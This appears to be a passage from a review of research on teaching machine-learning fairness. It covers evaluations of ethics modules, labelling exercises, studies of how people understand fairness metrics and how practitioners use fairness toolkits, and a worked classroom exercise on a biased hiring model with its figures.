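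*Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (2021) describes a more technical course, in which students reproduce published papers and try the methods on new data or with different settings. They learn to check whether a result still holds. But somebody else has already chosen the target and the definition of fairness, and those are often the hardest decisions in practice.

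### Ethics inside technical courses

Saltz and colleagues argued in *Integrating ethics within machine learning courses* (2019) that ethics should be taught within technical courses. They supplied questions for finding problems in a project and example modules that leave the core content intact. Harvard's *Embedded EthiCS* programme adds sessions on ethical reasoning to courses throughout the computer science curriculum. In its pilot, 85% of students agreed that the sessions increased their interest, according to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), but this is weak evidence of what they could do afterwards.

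Northeastern University has evaluated a similar programme in more detail. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, 2022) describes two 100-minute sessions in a machine learning course. Students discussed what makes treatment and outcomes fair, then played a web game in which they tried to design a fair hiring procedure. For homework, they listed the people a university admissions model would affect and how their interests might conflict. Students had to imagine these people's views, and the module did not include correcting a model.

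The researchers surveyed 189 students in five courses before and after such modules, using an agreement scale from 1 to 5. Agreement that technology design involves values at many points rose from 3.87 to 4.21. Agreement that designers should consider the moral implications of each choice rose by only 0.08. Agreement with a control statement that no module could have affected, about how sure students had been of their subject before they enrolled, rose by the same amount. Students also reported getting better at noticing ethical problems, but the researchers did not test whether they had, and the study had no comparison group.

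*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* summarises a 2023 comparison in which several modules in one semester raised students' confidence in their abilities no further than one module did. Confidence fell between semesters, but later modules could raise it again, which is a reason to spread sessions over a degree. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) found that students who had taken ethics courses felt more able to bring about change, but also had more faith in technical solutions to social problems. The courses may not have caused either difference, since students who choose them may already differ from those who don't.

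### Demonstrations and labelling exercises

Google's interactive loan demonstration lets learners move the threshold for each of two invented groups and watch the approvals, mistakes and bank's profit change. Afterwards, they should be able to explain why a single threshold can produce unequal true positive rates. The demonstration assumes that the bank has chosen the right target and that every recorded outcome is correct. It does not address whether the law allows separate thresholds.

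Labelling data by hand again raises the question of whether the outcomes are correct. In *Data annotations as pedagogical hints* (Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues, 2026), Dutch and Danish students rated the hair visible in photographs of skin lesions as none, some or a lot. Hair can mislead a model that diagnoses lesions. Across 23 groups of students, agreement within each group ranged from 0.27 to 0.82 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

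Among the students who completed a survey, the share reporting a good or full understanding of bias in models rose from 45% before the exercise to 79% after it. They gave both ratings after the exercise, so the first relied on memory. The Dutch students had calculated their own kappa and found disagreement, yet most reported that their group had reached a consensus. Many wanted clearer instructions so that they would disagree less. Such instructions can produce agreement without removing a prejudice that the labellers share.

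### What people understand when somebody tests them

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well 349 members of the public understood fairness rules for hiring. Each was randomly assigned one of four rules: demographic parity, equalized odds, equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates. One question was whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. Participants scored 53% on average. Seven of the nine original questions were true-or-false or yes-or-no, so someone guessing would have scored only slightly worse.

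People scored lowest on equal false negative rates, 11 percentage points below demographic parity after adjustment for education. The comparison is rough because the researchers had dropped unreliable questions separately for each rule and kept only four for this one. The rule equalises the shares of qualified men and women who are *rejected*, which is equivalent to equal opportunity, where the shares *accepted* are equalised. Describing the rule in terms of acceptances might help, but the study didn't test that.

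Participants' confidence that they understood their rule was unrelated to their scores, although the two had been related in a smaller survey of 147 people that covered only demographic parity. Most of the classroom evaluations depend on self-reported gains, which are therefore weak evidence of learning. People who understood the rule better also liked it slightly less, so public approval of a fairness rule may partly reflect misunderstanding.

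Technical training doesn't solve the problem. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, studied 37 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on how choices at each stage of development can cause harm, each team picked a field such as lending or medicine. The teams had 30 minutes to discuss what the model would predict, what harm it might do, what would cause that harm and how to remedy it. Each student wrote their own answers.

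Many answers were too vague to act on. The finance team blamed lending disparities on "biases of developers". The child welfare team pointed out that a tool recorded race only as White, Black or Other, but this could not plausibly have caused the harm to Black families that they were trying to explain. Students in the organ transplant team disagreed about whether the model should predict who *would* receive an organ or who *should*. These students had chosen the course, so a typical class might do worse. Nobody tested them before the lecture, so the study can't show how much the lecture helped.

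### What practitioners do with toolkits

In a lab session with Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360, learners typically measure a disparity, apply a ready-made correction and measure again. They learn to run the code, but neither toolkit helps much with the earlier work of choosing a target and examining the data.

Deng and colleagues watched 11 practitioners use both toolkits for the first time. They were asked to build a model that would help teachers decide which Portuguese secondary school students needed tutoring, using about 650 records. Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features, without considering proxies. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. Most copied code from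 the tutorials, and only one tried to work out the implications of the choice of metric or sensitive features.

The sessions were short, which encourages copying, but practitioners described similar pressure at work, so training one engineer will achieve little if managers allow no time for fairness work. In the survey, 14 of 24 said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem, and only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for handling one. Earlier research that Deng and colleagues summarise describes similar problems. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed and surveyed product teams and found many mismatches between the methods researchers offer and the problems the teams face, and Madaio and colleagues (2020) studied the organisational barriers in workshops with practitioners.

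Of the 27 engineers who responded, 21 would also consult legal or regulatory experts about a fairness problem. None of these evaluations tested law students or practising lawyers, or followed learners into a job to see whether they built fairer models. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (November 2026) still lists as an open question whether students who are taught ethics in theory courses use it in later technical courses.

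### A class exercise on the hiring example

A teacher can test learners' reasoning rather than their confidence with an exercise of about two hours. It starts with Black and colleagues' written questions and adds the law, a correction and a defence. Learners receive the table of decisions, in which group A is men and group B is women. They are told that the developer trained the model on managers' old ratings and included career breaks, but not sex, as a feature. They may assume that a later skills assessment correctly identified who was qualified.

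1. **Name a possible source of bias.** Each learner writes down a cause, how it would lower women's scores, and what evidence would rule it out. The teacher then gives teams only the evidence they ask for. A team that asks about career breaks learns that the model selects 60 of the 120 qualified women with a break and 150 of the 180 without. For qualified men, it selects 12 of 25 and 388 of 475. Men and women with the same career pattern have nearly equal chances, so breaks explain almost all of the gap in true positive rates.
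2. **Classify the discrimination.** On these facts, US learners should suspect disparate impact and UK learners indirect discrimination. The teacher then produces an email in which a director asks the developer to keep the penalty for breaks because it screens out mothers. The numbers stay the same, but the US case becomes disparate treatment.
3. **Choose a criterion.** Learners say whom each kind of error harms and what their criterion ignores. The rest of this example uses equal opportunity.
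4. **Apply one correction.** Some teams accept a random third of the rejected women. Others remove the penalty for breaks, assuming that the model would then treat people with breaks like people of the same sex without them. They also need the figures for unqualified applicants. The model selects 10 of 280 women with a break and 60 of 420 without, and 1 of 25 men with a break and 99 of 475 without.
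5. **Defend the result.** Classmates question each team in the roles of a rejected man, a woman without a career break and the employer's lawyer. Role-play can't replace the views of real applicants, so the teacher could invite someone who has returned to work after a break.

| | Present model | Accept a third of rejected women | Remove the penalty for breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men selected | 280, 500 | 520, 500 | 350, 513 |
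| True positive rate, women and men | 70%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 83%, 82% |
| False positive rate, women and men | 10%, 20% | 40%, 20% | 14%, 21% |
| Precision among women | 75% | 46% | 71% |
| Lower selection rate divided by higher | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

The first correction passes the four-fifths rule, but it bases decisions on sex, and most of the women it adds are unqualified. Removing the penalty selects more qualified women with far fewer poor hires, but it fails the four-fifths rule. It also selects 863 people, so if the employer has only 780 jobs, the team has to decide who loses a place. A real developer would have to retrain the model and check it for other proxies.

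Several weeks later, the teacher can check whether the learning has lasted by setting a similar case about lending and marking it the same way.

Several mistakes are likely:

- Learners treat a passed metric as proof of fairness. Both corrections achieve equal opportunity almost exactly, so the teacher can ask each team which other figure in its column a critic would attack.
- They propose deleting sex from the data, although the model never had it.
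- They blame "biased data". The teacher should ask who recorded what wrongly, and how that lowers a particular applicant's score.
- They let the software choose the problem. Teams should write down their target and criterion before they open a toolkit.
- They read the four-fifths rule as a verdict. A ratio of 0.68 calls for a justification, and a ratio of 0.96 doesn't make a decision based on sex lawful.
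- They recommend human oversight without saying what the person would check or when they should overrule the model.
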